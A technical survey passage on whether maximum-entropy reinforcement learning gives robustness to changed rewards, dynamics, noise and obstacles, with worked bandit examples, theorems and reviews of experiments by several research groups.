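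max over π of min over (r̃, p̃) of E[ Σ r̃(s,a) ]

Whether randomness helps depends heavily on the robust set. An adversary that could block both doors would defeat every policy, and one that could change nothing would leave the deterministic policy optimal. Between these extremes, randomness can help because the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw, as in rock-paper-scissors.

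### How the entropy bonus limits an adversary

Take a task with a single decision and n actions, in which the adversary may change only the rewards. Let Δ(a) = r(a) − r̃(a) be the amount by which it lowers the reward for action a, so a negative Δ(a) means that it raises the reward. The policy then loses Σ π(a)Δ(a) on average. Suppose the robust set contains every change for which

Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ n

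where α is the temperature. Leaving all the rewards alone meets this limit exactly, because each of the n terms is then 1. The exponential curves upward, so an adversary that lowers one reward has to raise others by more in total.

The log-sum-exp formula from MaxEnt RL gives the most that the adversary can take. It is the largest possible sum of average value and weighted entropy. With Δ in place of the action values, every policy therefore satisfies

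Σ π(a)Δ(a) + αH(π) ≤ α log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ α log n

where the second step uses the limit on the adversary. The loss is thus at most α log n − αH(π). The adversary can inflict exactly this loss by choosing Δ(a) = α log(nπ(a)), which uses up its whole allowance. What remains is the worst-case return:

Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π) − α log n

A deterministic policy has no entropy and can lose the full α log n, while a stochastic policy can lose at most α log n minus its entropy bonus. Since α log n is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises the MaxEnt objective also has the best worst case.

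The argument extends to tasks with many steps because changing the rewards does not change which states a given policy visits. If the limit holds in every state, the losses add up over the visits. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this guarantee and also covers penalties for moving away from any reference policy. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform.

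### A bandit with rewards 2 and 1

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with a two-armed bandit, a task with one choice between two slot machines, where one pays 2 and the other pays 1. At temperature 1, the MaxEnt policy plays the better machine with probability 0.73. The table compares it with two simpler policies when the sum of exp(Δ) is limited to 2.

| Policy | Return with the original rewards | Most damaging rewards (better arm, worse arm) | Worst-case return |
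|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better arm | 2.00 | close to 1.31, extremely high | 1.31 |
| MaxEnt (0.73 and 0.27) | 1.73 | 1.62, 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 2, 1 | 1.50 |

The adversary's best response to the MaxEnt policy is to make the arms' rewards equal. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this is a familiar property of equilibrium in games, where each side leaves the other indifferent between its options. The adversary can do nothing against a policy that chooses between the two arms with equal probability, but that policy gives up too much reward even before the adversary acts.

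The adversary can't lower the better arm's reward without raising the worse arm's, so the player who always picks the better arm loses 0.69 only when the other arm has become much more rewarding. Cutting the better arm's reward from 2 to 1.4, for example, requires raising the other's to at least 2.73. Much of the protection this set provides is therefore against missing a better option that has appeared elsewhere.

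The set must be larger to cover a plain loss of reward. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget ε, which raises the limit from n to n·exp(ε/α) and lowers every policy's worst case by ε. Covering a fall in the better arm's reward from 2 to 1, with no other change, requires a budget of 0.62. The MaxEnt policy's guarantee is then 1.00, exactly what it would earn after that fall.

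The guarantee is much weaker for large changes. Suppose going left at the two doors now gives a return of 0 instead of 10, while going right still gives 9.5. The set must have a budget of 9.3 to include this change, and at that budget the MaxEnt policy's guaranteed return at temperature 1 is only 0.47. Its actual return would be 3.6, because it goes right on 38% of its visits, while the always-left policy's return would be 0.

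A policy with a better worst case than another can still do worse under some changes in the set. Eysenbach and Levine give an example with continuous actions between −10 and 10, where the agent's penalty is the squared distance between its action and a target. The adversary halves this penalty and moves the target. With a limit scaled to the length of the interval and no extra budget, it can move the target by about 1.4. A policy that always aims at the old target then has a penalty of 1.04, while the MaxEnt policy has a penalty of 1.29 because its random spread adds to the error.

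### What the choice of robust set changes

Eysenbach and Levine's version of the limit has 1 where the version above has n. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged but distorts what the guarantee means. In the bandit, the worst-case rewards become 2.31 for both arms, more than either arm paid originally. As Brekelmans and colleagues note, such a set leaves out the original reward and contains only increases. It also shrinks as the temperature rises, which led Eysenbach and Levine to the surprising conclusion that more entropy might make a policy less robust. With n as the limit, the set grows with temperature instead:

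| Temperature | Most that one arm can lose | MaxEnt return, original rewards | MaxEnt worst case | Better arm's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1.52 | 1.51 | −4.93 |

A higher temperature protects against a stronger adversary, but it lowers the agent's return even if no adversary appears. At temperature 10, the agent's return with the original rewards is barely better than if it chose actions by coin flip.

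Randomness helps here because the adversary's limit applies to the two arms jointly. If the adversary could instead lower each arm's reward by up to 0.69 independently, it would lower both, and every policy would lose 0.69. Always playing the better arm would then guarantee 1.31, and the MaxEnt policy only 1.04. More generally, a deterministic policy can be optimal if the adversary chooses its change separately for each state and action, but the best policy may have to be stochastic if the changes for different actions in the same state depend on each other (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*).

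Derman and colleagues start from the changes that a user wants to guard against and derive the matching penalty. Suppose the rewards in a state may change by any amounts whose squares sum to at most ρ². The policy's loss there is then

ρ √( Σ π(a|s)² )

The square root is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for a coin flip between two actions. In the bandit, always playing the better arm is still best for any ρ up to 1, so a user who expects only small changes of this kind has no reason to randomise. At ρ = 2, the best policy plays the better arm 69% of the time, and its worst case is 0.18, compared with 0 for always playing that arm.

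Derman and colleagues can also recover the entropy bonus exactly, but only from a robust set that depends on the policy, so the adversary differs for each policy. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a larger set from the same bonus. Both sets give the same worst-case return for a given policy, so the claim that training with entropy "solves a robust problem" is incomplete unless the problem is specified.

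Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, show that the connection holds for any objective that is concave in the policy's visit frequencies, meaning that its graph never curves upward. Such an objective equals the lowest of the flat surfaces that touch its graph from above, and each surface is an ordinary reward function plus a constant. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as playing against an adversary that picks the surface. The result covers many kinds of entropy bonus, as well as imitation learning, where the objective rewards similarity to an expert's behaviour.

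Husain and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, but this is weaker than it sounds. In the bandit, both arms give a reward of 1.62 under the adversary's choice, so every policy is optimal. In longer tasks with an entropy bonus, the adversary's reward has the form V(s) − γE V(s′), which also makes all actions in a state equally good. Derman and colleagues point out that the result does not lead to the usual step-by-step algorithms, because it concerns visit frequencies over the whole task.

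Eysenbach and Levine also prove a converse. For any collection of reward functions, some MaxEnt problem has a solution that maximizes the worst-case return over the collection. The proof sets the MaxEnt reward to log π*(a|s), where π* is a policy that already solves the robust problem, so constructing this reward requires already knowing the solution.

### Changed dynamics

Changing the dynamics is harder to analyse, because it changes which states the agent visits. For example, a slippery floor may take the robot to places that it hardly ever saw in training. Eysenbach and Levine still obtain a lower bound on the return. It holds for episodes of T steps in which every reward is positive, and the agent must train on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

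r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a)

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which favours places where the outcome is already uncertain. The robust set contains all dynamics p̃ for which

E[ Σ log Σ p(s′|s,a) / p̃(s′|s,a) ] ≤ ε

The outer sum runs over the steps of the episode and the inner one over all actions and next states. The average is over episodes under the training dynamics p, so the adversary can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many.

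The proof turns changed dynamics into a kind of changed reward:

1. The return under p̃ is at least an average over training episodes in which each episode has a weight equal to the product of p̃/p over its steps.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applying this once to the episodes and once to the rewards within each episode leaves log T, the average of log r, and a loss equal to the sum of log(p/p̃).
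3. That loss has the same form as the loss from an adversary that changes rewards, with pairs of action and next state in place of actions. The earlier argument limits it to ε minus the entropy of the pairs, which is the policy entropy plus the entropy of the next state.

The result is

worst-case return ≥ T exp( J̄(π) − ε )

where J̄(π) is the MaxEnt objective at temperature 1, computed with the pessimistic reward and the training dynamics.

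Eysenbach and Levine's printed theorem omits the budget ε from the exponent, but the bound fails without it. In a ten-step task with two actions per step, deterministic dynamics and a reward of 1 at every step, every policy has a return of 10. A coin-flipping policy has a total entropy of 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so the printed formula would guarantee a return of 10,240. The smallest set that includes the unchanged dynamics has an ε of 6.9, and subtracting this from the exponent lowers the guarantee to 10. Ashlag and colleagues include ε in their own formulas and note that some earlier work neglected it.

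Eysenbach and Levine also show that the robust set grows with policy entropy. They find that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, and conclude that a higher temperature gives a larger set. When the guarantee is written with ε in the exponent, one more unit of entropy allows one more unit of budget at the same guaranteed return, provided that the average log reward does not fall. In practice it usually falls, because the agent takes worse actions more often.

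The bound can be very loose. In the ten-step example, a deterministic policy has no entropy to offset the 6.9, so its guaranteed return is about 0.01. Its actual return is 10, the same as that of the coin-flipping policy. A higher bound therefore does not prove that one policy is more robust than another.

The robust set also excludes the standard example of boxes blocking a corridor. In training, going left always took the robot into the left corridor. If it now never does, p̃ is zero where p is 1, and the ratio is infinite. This is true however rarely the robot goes left, because the sum includes every action. If the robot still gets through 10% of the time, the corridor uses 1.7 more units of budget than an open one, and at 1% it uses 3.9 more. This extra amount grows without limit as the chance of getting through approaches zero. SMERL's robust set, by contrast, can include a blocked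 route if another near-optimal one remains open.

The theorem covers some displacements in a task with random noise. In an example from Eysenbach and Levine, the next position is drawn from a Gaussian centred on a predictable point. Moving that point by β adds β²/2 to the budget at each step. But the adversary must also widen the noise, because otherwise the ratio grows without limit far from the centre.

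### What the theorem does not promise for the training reward

Most people train MaxEnt agents on the ordinary reward, not the pessimistic one. Eysenbach and Levine state that such an agent is not guaranteed to be robust to changed dynamics for the reward it trained on. In contrast, the guarantee for changed rewards is defined relative to the training reward itself.

Training on an ordinary reward R still optimises a bound for some other reward. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, that other reward is proportional to exp(TR), where T is the episode length. Over an episode of 100 steps, rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then become values that differ by a factor of about 22,000. A guarantee for the sum of these values implies very little about the sum of the original rewards, because a few good steps can outweigh all the others.

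Applying the theorem correctly has its own drawbacks. In a 100-step task, rewards of 10 and 1 become 0.023 and 0, so an agent at temperature 1 would choose the larger one only 50.6% of the time if the choice had no later consequences. The theorem also doesn't allow rewards of zero, which excludes tasks that give a reward only at the goal. Negative rewards, such as the robot's −0.5 per step, are excluded too unless someone adds a constant. And if transitions are more random in some states than in others, the agent needs to know the dynamics well enough to compute the entropy of the next state.

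A corollary extends the bound to an adversary that changes both rewards and dynamics. But Derman and colleagues consider the connection between entropy and robustness to changed dynamics weak, because it is an inequality and applies only to particular robust sets. Eysenbach and Levine themselves say that MaxEnt RL may not be robust for the sets researchers use more often.

### Local and global changes

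Policy entropy is only one way to spread behaviour out. Ashlag and colleagues study state entropy instead. For an adversary that changes rewards, they prove that the worst-case return is

E[r] + α( H(d) − log N ) − ε

where d is the distribution of the agent's visits over the N states. The formula has the same form as the one for policy entropy, with states in place of actions.

Policy-entropy and state-entropy bonuses protect against different adversaries. With policy entropy, the most damaging change to an action's reward depends only on how likely the policy is to take that action in that state, so the protection is local. With state entropy, the most damaging change depends on how often the agent visits the state, so the adversary can respond to the agent's overall behaviour and lower the rewards along the route the agent takes most often.

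Suppose a building has 100 places, and a robot divides its time evenly among ten of them along a single route. At temperature 1 and with no extra budget, the adversary can lower the robot's average reward per step by log 10, or 2.3. If the robot uses two separate routes of ten places equally often, the loss falls to log 5, or 1.6. Randomizing among actions that all keep the robot on the same route would not reduce the loss, even if it maximized policy entropy.

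The temperature also changes how concentrated the damage can be. Ashlag and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, no state can lose more than ε of reward, while as it grows without limit, only the average loss over all states cannot exceed ε. In the second case, with 100 states and an ε of 0.1, the adversary could reduce the reward in a single state by 10 without raising it anywhere else. This is closer to the effect of a real obstacle, which does a lot of damage in one place.

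For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues give a lower bound with a similar structure to Eysenbach and Levine's, including the logarithm of the reward:

worst-case return ≥ exp( E[log r] + α( H(d) − log N ) − ε )

Here, whether a change belongs to the robust set depends on how often the policy visits each state before and after the change. The set always includes the unchanged dynamics, which is an improvement on the earlier set, but it still excludes any change that makes a state the policy used to visit unreachable. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature gives the same robust set and never improves the lower bound, which worsens unless the policy is uniform. Neither bound has to be close to the true worst case, so Ashlag and colleagues don't conclude that policy entropy is useless.

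State entropy is also harder to measure. The agent can calculate policy entropy from its own action probabilities, but must estimate state entropy from the states it has visited. In a state space with D dimensions, the error of the usual estimator shrinks like n^(−1/D) with the number of trajectories n, compared with n^(−1/2) for the average return. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories for the return, but about a thousand times as many for state entropy in ten dimensions. An estimate from a single trajectory can also reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent scores best by always taking the longest route to the goal.

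### Why no entropy bonus can be exact for changed dynamics

For changed rewards, the entropy bonus gives the worst-case return exactly. Ashlag and colleagues prove that nothing similar is possible for changed dynamics. Let Ω(π,p) be any bonus or penalty that depends on the policy and the training dynamics but not on the reward. Suppose that, for some robust set that also ignores the reward, the following held for every reward function:

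worst-case average reward = average reward under p + Ω(π,p)

Now let the reward be a constant c for every state and action. The agent receives c at each step under any dynamics, so the worst case is also c. The equation becomes c = c + Ω(π,p), so Ω(π,p) = 0. Since Ω doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for all other rewards too. The policy and the dynamics were arbitrary, so the only such bonus is always zero. This rules out policy entropy, state entropy and any combination of them, because none of these depends on the reward.

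This is compatible with the lower bounds because an inequality can hold without being exact. Suppose the constant reward is 10 and the agent visits half of the states equally often and the rest never. At temperature 1 and with no extra budget, Ashlag and colleagues' bound guarantees at least 5. The true worst case is 10, so the bound is correct but only half the true value. The theorem shows only that no correction independent of the reward can close this gap for every task.

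A penalty that takes account of the reward can do better. Derman and colleagues prove that the exact penalty for changed dynamics depends on the values of the states. This makes sense, because an unexpected move to another state does harm only if that state is worth less. In the simplest case, with limits ρ on the change in rewards and η on the change in dynamics, the penalty in each state is

( ρ + ηγ‖v‖ ) √( Σ π(a|s)² )

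where ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared state values.

The simple formula is more pessimistic than it needs to be because it allows changes after which the probabilities of the next states no longer add up to 1. It therefore subtracts a penalty even when the reward is constant. The method's convergence proof also requires small changes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, η has to be below about 0.001. But the calculation is fast. Evaluating a policy on a small grid took 0.02 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for a standard robust method.

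### Bad luck without any change

A robust robot may also need to avoid rare disasters in the environment it trained in. A common measure of this is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature above zero and any size of loss, there is a task in which the policy trained with an entropy bonus has a CVaR that much worse than the ordinary optimal policy's.

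Their construction offers the agent a safe action and a risky one with almost the same average return. Suppose the safe action always returns 10, while the risky one returns −1,000 a quarter of the time and about 347 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. The ordinary optimal policy always chooses the safe action, so every episode returns 10. At temperature 1, a MaxEnt policy depends only on the difference of 0.1 between the averages and chooses the risky action 47.5% of the time. It then gets −1,000 in 12% of episodes, so the worst 10% have an average return of −1,000, although the overall average falls by only 0.05. Replacing −1,000 with −1,000,000 and raising the good outcome to keep the average at 9.9 would leave the policy unchanged but make its worst episodes a thousand times worse.

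The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. If the risky action had an average return of 10.1, the ordinary optimal policy would take it every time, and the worst fifth of its episodes would return −1,000. The MaxEnt policy would sometimes take the safe action, and its worst fifth would average about −650. Neither policy accounts for risk, so which one does better depends on the task.

The lower bounds for changed dynamics don't rule out this kind of harm. They limit how far the average return can fall when the dynamics change, whereas here the dynamics stay the same and the average hardly moves. They also require positive rewards and training on the logarithm of those rewards, which makes very low rewards count for more. The agent in the example trained on ordinary returns, so a large enough reward could offset a small chance of disaster.

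## Do entropy-regularised policies withstand disturbances in experiments?

The lower bounds for changed dynamics are loose, don't cover blocked corridors, and mostly apply to a reward that few people train on. A user can't predict from them whether an ordinary SAC agent will keep running when its body gets heavier. Several groups have tested robustness directly by training agents without disturbances and then introducing them.

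The most informative tests train two agents with the same algorithm and vary only the temperature. Comparing SAC with TD3 is harder to interpret, because TD3 also updates its policy less often and adds noise to the actions in its training targets, which smooths its value estimates. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) name TD3 as the standard method in their best-known test, where a robot must push a puck past a new obstacle. According to the appendix, however, they ran the SAC code with the entropy coefficient cut from 0.01 to 0.00001, so the comparison is much fairer than it first looks.

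Results also depend on how the agent picks its actions during the test. With boxes in the left corridor, the robot at the two doors still reaches the dock in 38% of episodes if it samples from its temperature-1 policy, but never if it always takes the most likely action.

### Noisy observations

A sensor error makes an agent act as if it were in a slightly different state. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so even a slight error can soon matter. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train controllers for two such systems, the three-variable Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves. They trained ten models without noise at each of five levels of entropy bonus, including zero. They then added Gaussian noise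 of three strengths to the observations and measured the percentage increase in total cost.

On the Lorenz system, the rise tended to shrink as the entropy bonus increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it shrank up to an intermediate bonus and then grew again, especially at the highest bonus.

The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the controllers trained on the same ordinary objective for the rest. The early bonus must have changed where training ended up, as Ahmed and colleagues' work on smoother landscapes would suggest. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the difference in the network weights. The product of the norms of a network's layers limits how strongly its output can react to its input. If that limit is 5, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 0.5. The product fell as the entropy bonus rose, though on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky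 system this again held only up to a threshold. The product and robustness changed direction together, but this is a correlation, so smaller weights may not be what made the controllers robust.

A percentage rise can be misleading, though. If noise raises one controller's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 25, the first has the larger percentage rise (50% against 25%) but the lower cost both with and without noise.

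Eysenbach and Levine tested a constant error instead of random noise. In their main text, a robot arm has to press a button after somebody has moved the button's box. According to the appendix, they shifted only the observed position, so the arm reached for a place where the button wasn't. A SAC policy trained with an entropy coefficient of 10 did better than one with a coefficient near zero. The high-entropy policy had learned to press the button in many different poses, and some of them still worked. The averages come from only ten episodes.

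### Noisy actions

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied whether an agent stays out of danger when noise disturbs its actions. They explain the effect of entropy by the number of safe actions in each state. On a grid with four possible moves, the entropy of a choice is at most log 4, about 1.39. Next to a fenced-off cliff only three moves remain, so the limit is log 3, about 1.10. Taking three steps along the cliff therefore loses up to 0.86 points at temperature 1 and 3.45 at temperature 4. Staying one row further away adds one step and so loses one point. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely path moves away from the edge.

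In the robot tests, a large penalty for failure replaced the fence. It has nearly the same effect, because it leads to a policy that hardly ever takes dangerous actions. Massiani and colleagues trained SAC without action noise at ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 seeds each. They then tested each policy by adding uniform noise to its most likely action and counting how many of 100 episodes passed without a failure.

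The first task was to balance a pendulum. The policy got the most reward by leaning the pendulum toward 40 degrees, where the motor was too weak to hold it, and failed if the pendulum passed 90 degrees. In the second task, the one-legged Hopper had to move forward without falling. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure. Noise of ±2 for the pendulum, or ±1 for Hopper, is as large as the full range of the motors.

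| Temperature | Pendulum, noise ±1 | Pendulum, noise ±2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise ±0.5 | Hopper, noise ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Random choices by the policy can't explain these large gains, because the test removed those choices. At higher temperatures the pendulum stayed closer to upright, so the motor had more strength to spare when the noise pushed it over.

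Some of the improvement came from caution, which lowered the robots' return. A user could make the pendulum equally cautious by setting a smaller target angle. Hopper moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some runs it learned to stand still, which counts as a complete success in this test because the robot doesn't fall. Results also varied widely between training runs. At temperature 0.8 and noise of ±1, Hopper's success rate averaged 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The lowest temperature was 0.1, so the experiment compares different amounts of entropy regularisation but has no baseline without it.

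### Heavier bodies, broken joints and denser traffic

Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper, after training. They compared SAC at a high and a very low temperature with plain DDPG and two adversarial training methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. Both adversarial methods train the agent against an opponent that learns to interfere with it. In PR-MDP the opponent sometimes replaces the agent's action with its own, and in NR-MDP it adds a disturbance to each action. Over five seeds, with 30 test episodes per policy, SAC at the high temperature performed about as well as the adversarial methods or better.

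SAC is much simpler because it has no opponent to train. But PR-MDP and NR-MDP build on DDPG, an older algorithm, so they may have lost for reasons unrelated to entropy. Eysenbach and Levine checked this by giving them larger networks, a second Q-network or five times as much exploration noise. Most of these changes made little difference, although PR-MDP with larger networks then performed best on Hopper with large masses. The second Q-network usually made the results worse, perhaps because relying on the lower of two estimates weakened the opponent. These changes don't turn DDPG into SAC, so SAC at a very low temperature is still a better control for the effect of entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude from their analysis and experiments that only relatively large entropy coefficients make a policy robust.

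In *Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout*, Bok, Mirchev and colleagues (2025) made more drastic changes to simulated bodies. They changed the length of a walker's torso and thighs, changed a four-legged robot's shin length and joint damping, and disabled single joints on three robots. On average, policies trained with an entropy bonus did better than those trained without one, but they did worse at one changed shin length and one changed torso length. The entropy-trained cheetah also got stuck at the start of every episode when a back hip joint was disabled.

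The team's full method, MELRO, adds planning to the entropy-trained policy. Before each step, it uses a learned model to predict the next few steps and adjusts its action distribution. The planning also includes an entropy bonus. MELRO did better than the entropy-trained policy alone under every change. Its strongest competitor was domain randomisation, which trains a single policy in many varied simulations. Domain randomisation did better than MELRO when the team changed lengths and damping, but worse when they disabled joints.

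The comparison gives each method a different advantage. Domain randomisation trained on the same kinds of change used in the test. MELRO didn't, but Bok and colleagues tuned its planning settings separately for each change, which would be impossible for unforeseen damage. They also chose the best trained models and tested those under ten seeds, so the results provide little evidence of how much training runs differ.

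Policies trained only in simulation had to move a real Franka robot arm to random points. Over 20 runs, MELRO ended 11.7% closer to the target on average than the entropy-trained policy without planning. The policies trained without entropy never produced actions stable and safe enough to run. Bok and colleagues think these policies had explored too little during training. If so, their failure is evidence for the exploration claim rather than the robustness claim.

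A car's surroundings may change more than the car itself. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*, Polovina (2025) trained SAC to drive on a simulated highway with four fixed entropy coefficients and with automatic tuning, using five seeds. One test varied only the number of vehicles, from 10 to 130. The other also had fewer lanes and more aggressive drivers. The table shows the range of crash rates across traffic levels.

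| Entropy coefficient | Changed traffic density | Also fewer lanes and aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 64–71% |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 4–16% |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 10–16% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Automatic | 0–2% | 0–3% |

The agent with almost no entropy bonus did by far the worst, but it had also learned least in training, so its crashes may have little to do with the changed traffic. Comparing the agents with entropy coefficients of 0.2 and 0.9 is more informative. The 0.2 agent earned the most reward in training, while the 0.9 agent levelled off lower. In the harder test, however, the 0.2 agent crashed in at least 10% of episodes at every traffic level and the 0.9 agent in at most 4%, so a user who chose between them by training score would have picked the less robust one.

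### A push in the middle of an episode

A push disturbs the agent unexpectedly partway through an episode, whereas a heavier body affects it from the first step. In the puck task, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps and measured the average return over 100 episodes for each distance moved. SAC did well at every temperature when they left the puck alone, but only the agent with the highest temperature still did well when they moved it a long way.

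Random actions alone are unlikely to explain this. Once the puck is off its usual path, the arm has to reach it and push it from a new position, which an agent that has never done so won't manage by chance. An agent that pushes the puck along many routes in training has practised from more positions. The experiment varied only the temperature, so it is good evidence that entropy helped, but it doesn't establish that wider practice was the reason.

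Entropy isn't always the best protection against pushes, since the adversarial method RARL withstood them better than single-policy SAC in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

### New obstacles

Eysenbach and Levine also tested agents on a navigation task that required passing between costly regions to reach open ground. The MaxEnt policy had low entropy in the narrow part and higher entropy afterwards. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, this policy often got around it, while a policy from standard training hit it every time. With Gaussian noise added to its actions, the standard policy sometimes got around the obstacle too, but it strayed into the costly regions.

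In the best-known obstacle test, the puck task, only the MaxEnt policy often got past the obstacle. Eysenbach and Levine built the obstacle from three blocks, each 3 cm wide, and ran 100 episodes per policy. They started every episode from the same position, so the MaxEnt policy must have taken different routes mainly because it sampled its actions.

Ashlag and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 and reached a different conclusion. In their version, policy entropy spread the puck's paths a little around a single main route, and the obstacle blocked that route. An agent that was also rewarded for state entropy, that is, for spreading out the puck's positions, often got past the obstacle. Their result is better supported statistically, with 25 seeds and 200 episodes per seed, but the two tests differ in several ways.

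| | Eysenbach and Levine | Ashlag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SAC | PPO with a memory |
| Strength of the entropy bonus | Fixed coefficient of 0.01 | Largest that costs less than 5% of the ordinary return |
| Centre of the obstacle, in metres | (0.35, −0.23) | (0.55, −0.21) |
| Policy entropy alone | Often got past | Much less successful than with state entropy |

The choice of algorithm may matter most. Unlike PPO, SAC counts future entropy as part of the return, so it favours states from which several good routes remain open. Both tests involved policy entropy, but the incentive to keep different routes was therefore probably weaker in the second.

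The limit on lost return may have weakened it further. If the detour around the obstacle earned 12% less than the direct route on an empty table, an agent that used each route half the time would lose 6% of its return and break the 5% limit. This could help explain why policy entropy did worse than in the earlier test, but not why state entropy did better, because Ashlag and colleagues applied the same limit to both. The limit is sensible, since robustness is rarely worth losing half the return. Eysenbach and Levine instead chose a fixed coefficient for their obstacle test.

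The obstacles were also in different places, 20 cm apart. Both teams say the blocks lay roughly across the middle of the line from the puck's starting position to the goal. But the two rows of blocks slant in opposite directions, so the two lines from start to goal would be at right angles to each other. The puck can't have made the same journey in both tests, and one layout may have left the arm more room for a detour.

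State entropy had its own advantage because Ashlag and colleagues calculated it only from the puck's position on the table, which is what has to vary for the puck to avoid an obstacle. Someone who doesn't know what will change can't always choose the right measurement. The two results are compatible because policy entropy can produce different routes but doesn't do so reliably. To settle the matter, someone would have to test both bonuses with the same algorithm and layout, and with the same loss of ordinary return.

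Ashlag and colleagues ran a further experiment that helps separate the effects of policy entropy and state entropy. Their state-entropy agents normally received some policy entropy too, because training was unstable without it. They took an agent trained with both and trained it for two million more steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its policy entropy dropped a great deal, but its return and state entropy stayed the same, and it coped with the obstacle about as well as before. Its robustness depended much more on how widely the puck travelled than on how random each action was.

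They also trained agents with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, to cross an empty eight-by-eight grid, again with 25 seeds and 200 test episodes each. When they put a long wall across a random column, agents trained with a state-entropy bonus did much better than those trained with a policy-entropy bonus or no bonus. When they scattered seven single blocks over the grid instead, both bonuses helped, and policy entropy was slightly ahead. An agent can get around a single block with a small sideways step, but it needs a different route to get around a long wall.

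The advantage of state entropy depends on having enough data. The algorithm estimates state entropy by comparing the positions reached in a group of episodes. When Ashlag and colleagues used groups of only four episodes in the puck task, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance on the empty table hardly changed with group size, so a user who tested only there wouldn't notice the problem. Larger state-entropy bonuses improved results with the obstacle at first, but the gains then levelled off.

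Bok and colleagues trained policies to move a ball from the bottom of a maze to the top, then added three blocks in the middle. Without an entropy bonus, the ball got stuck in all 100 attempts. With a well-chosen bonus, more attempts succeeded, but the policy did much worse in the open maze, and the team had to use the blocked maze to find that bonus. MELRO lost little performance in the open maze and did better in the blocked one.

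Domain randomisation gave very different results depending on where blocks could appear in training. When they could appear only in the middle, the policy learned to go around the whole area and earned the highest average reward in the blocked maze. But it used only one path, so a block on that path would have stopped it. When blocks could appear on any path, the policy took roughly the shortest route and often ran into them.

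### Moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues moved the goal on their grid from the bottom-right corner to a random square, so the agent's surroundings stayed the same but its old behaviour no longer earned the reward. Agents trained with a policy-entropy bonus did better than agents trained without a bonus, and adding state entropy helped more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one.

An agent that doesn't know where the goal has gone can only search for it, so policies that cover more squares tend to do better on this test. A deterministic policy that swept through every square would find the goal in every episode, given enough time. Ashlag and colleagues rightly report success for all time limits, because a single limit could have favoured either a quick search or a thorough one.

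### Adversarial changes

Eysenbach and Levine also let an adversary choose the changes. In four standard control tasks, they compared SAC with two other methods. One trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and the other is fictitious play, in which an adversary picks the reward for each value update. They tested every policy on the worst reward in the theorem's robust set, and only SAC did well over five seeds.

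This result is nearly circular. The theorem already implies that the worst-case return over that set is, up to a constant, the ordinary return plus the weighted entropy, which is what SAC maximises. The test confirms that SAC maximises its objective, but not that it withstands the reward changes a user is likely to meet.

A small experiment with bandits comes closer to that. Eysenbach and Levine created ten problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions from which an adversary could choose. For each problem, they searched for a single reward function whose robust set contained all five, then used the MaxEnt policy for that function. On average, this policy reached 91% of the best possible worst-case return, compared with 60% for choosing arms at random and 56% for always playing the arm with the highest minimum reward. The method works only if the user can list the possible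 reward functions in advance, and it chooses the training reward specifically to make the policy robust instead of relying on whatever robustness an entropy bonus provides.

To test changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine had the adversary move the hole into which a robot had learned to insert a peg. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the MaxEnt policy used many. They searched for the most damaging shift for each policy with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries batches of candidates and moves toward the most harmful ones. Both policies succeeded nearly every time under small shifts. When the hole could move by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt policy still succeeded, and under larger shifts neither did.

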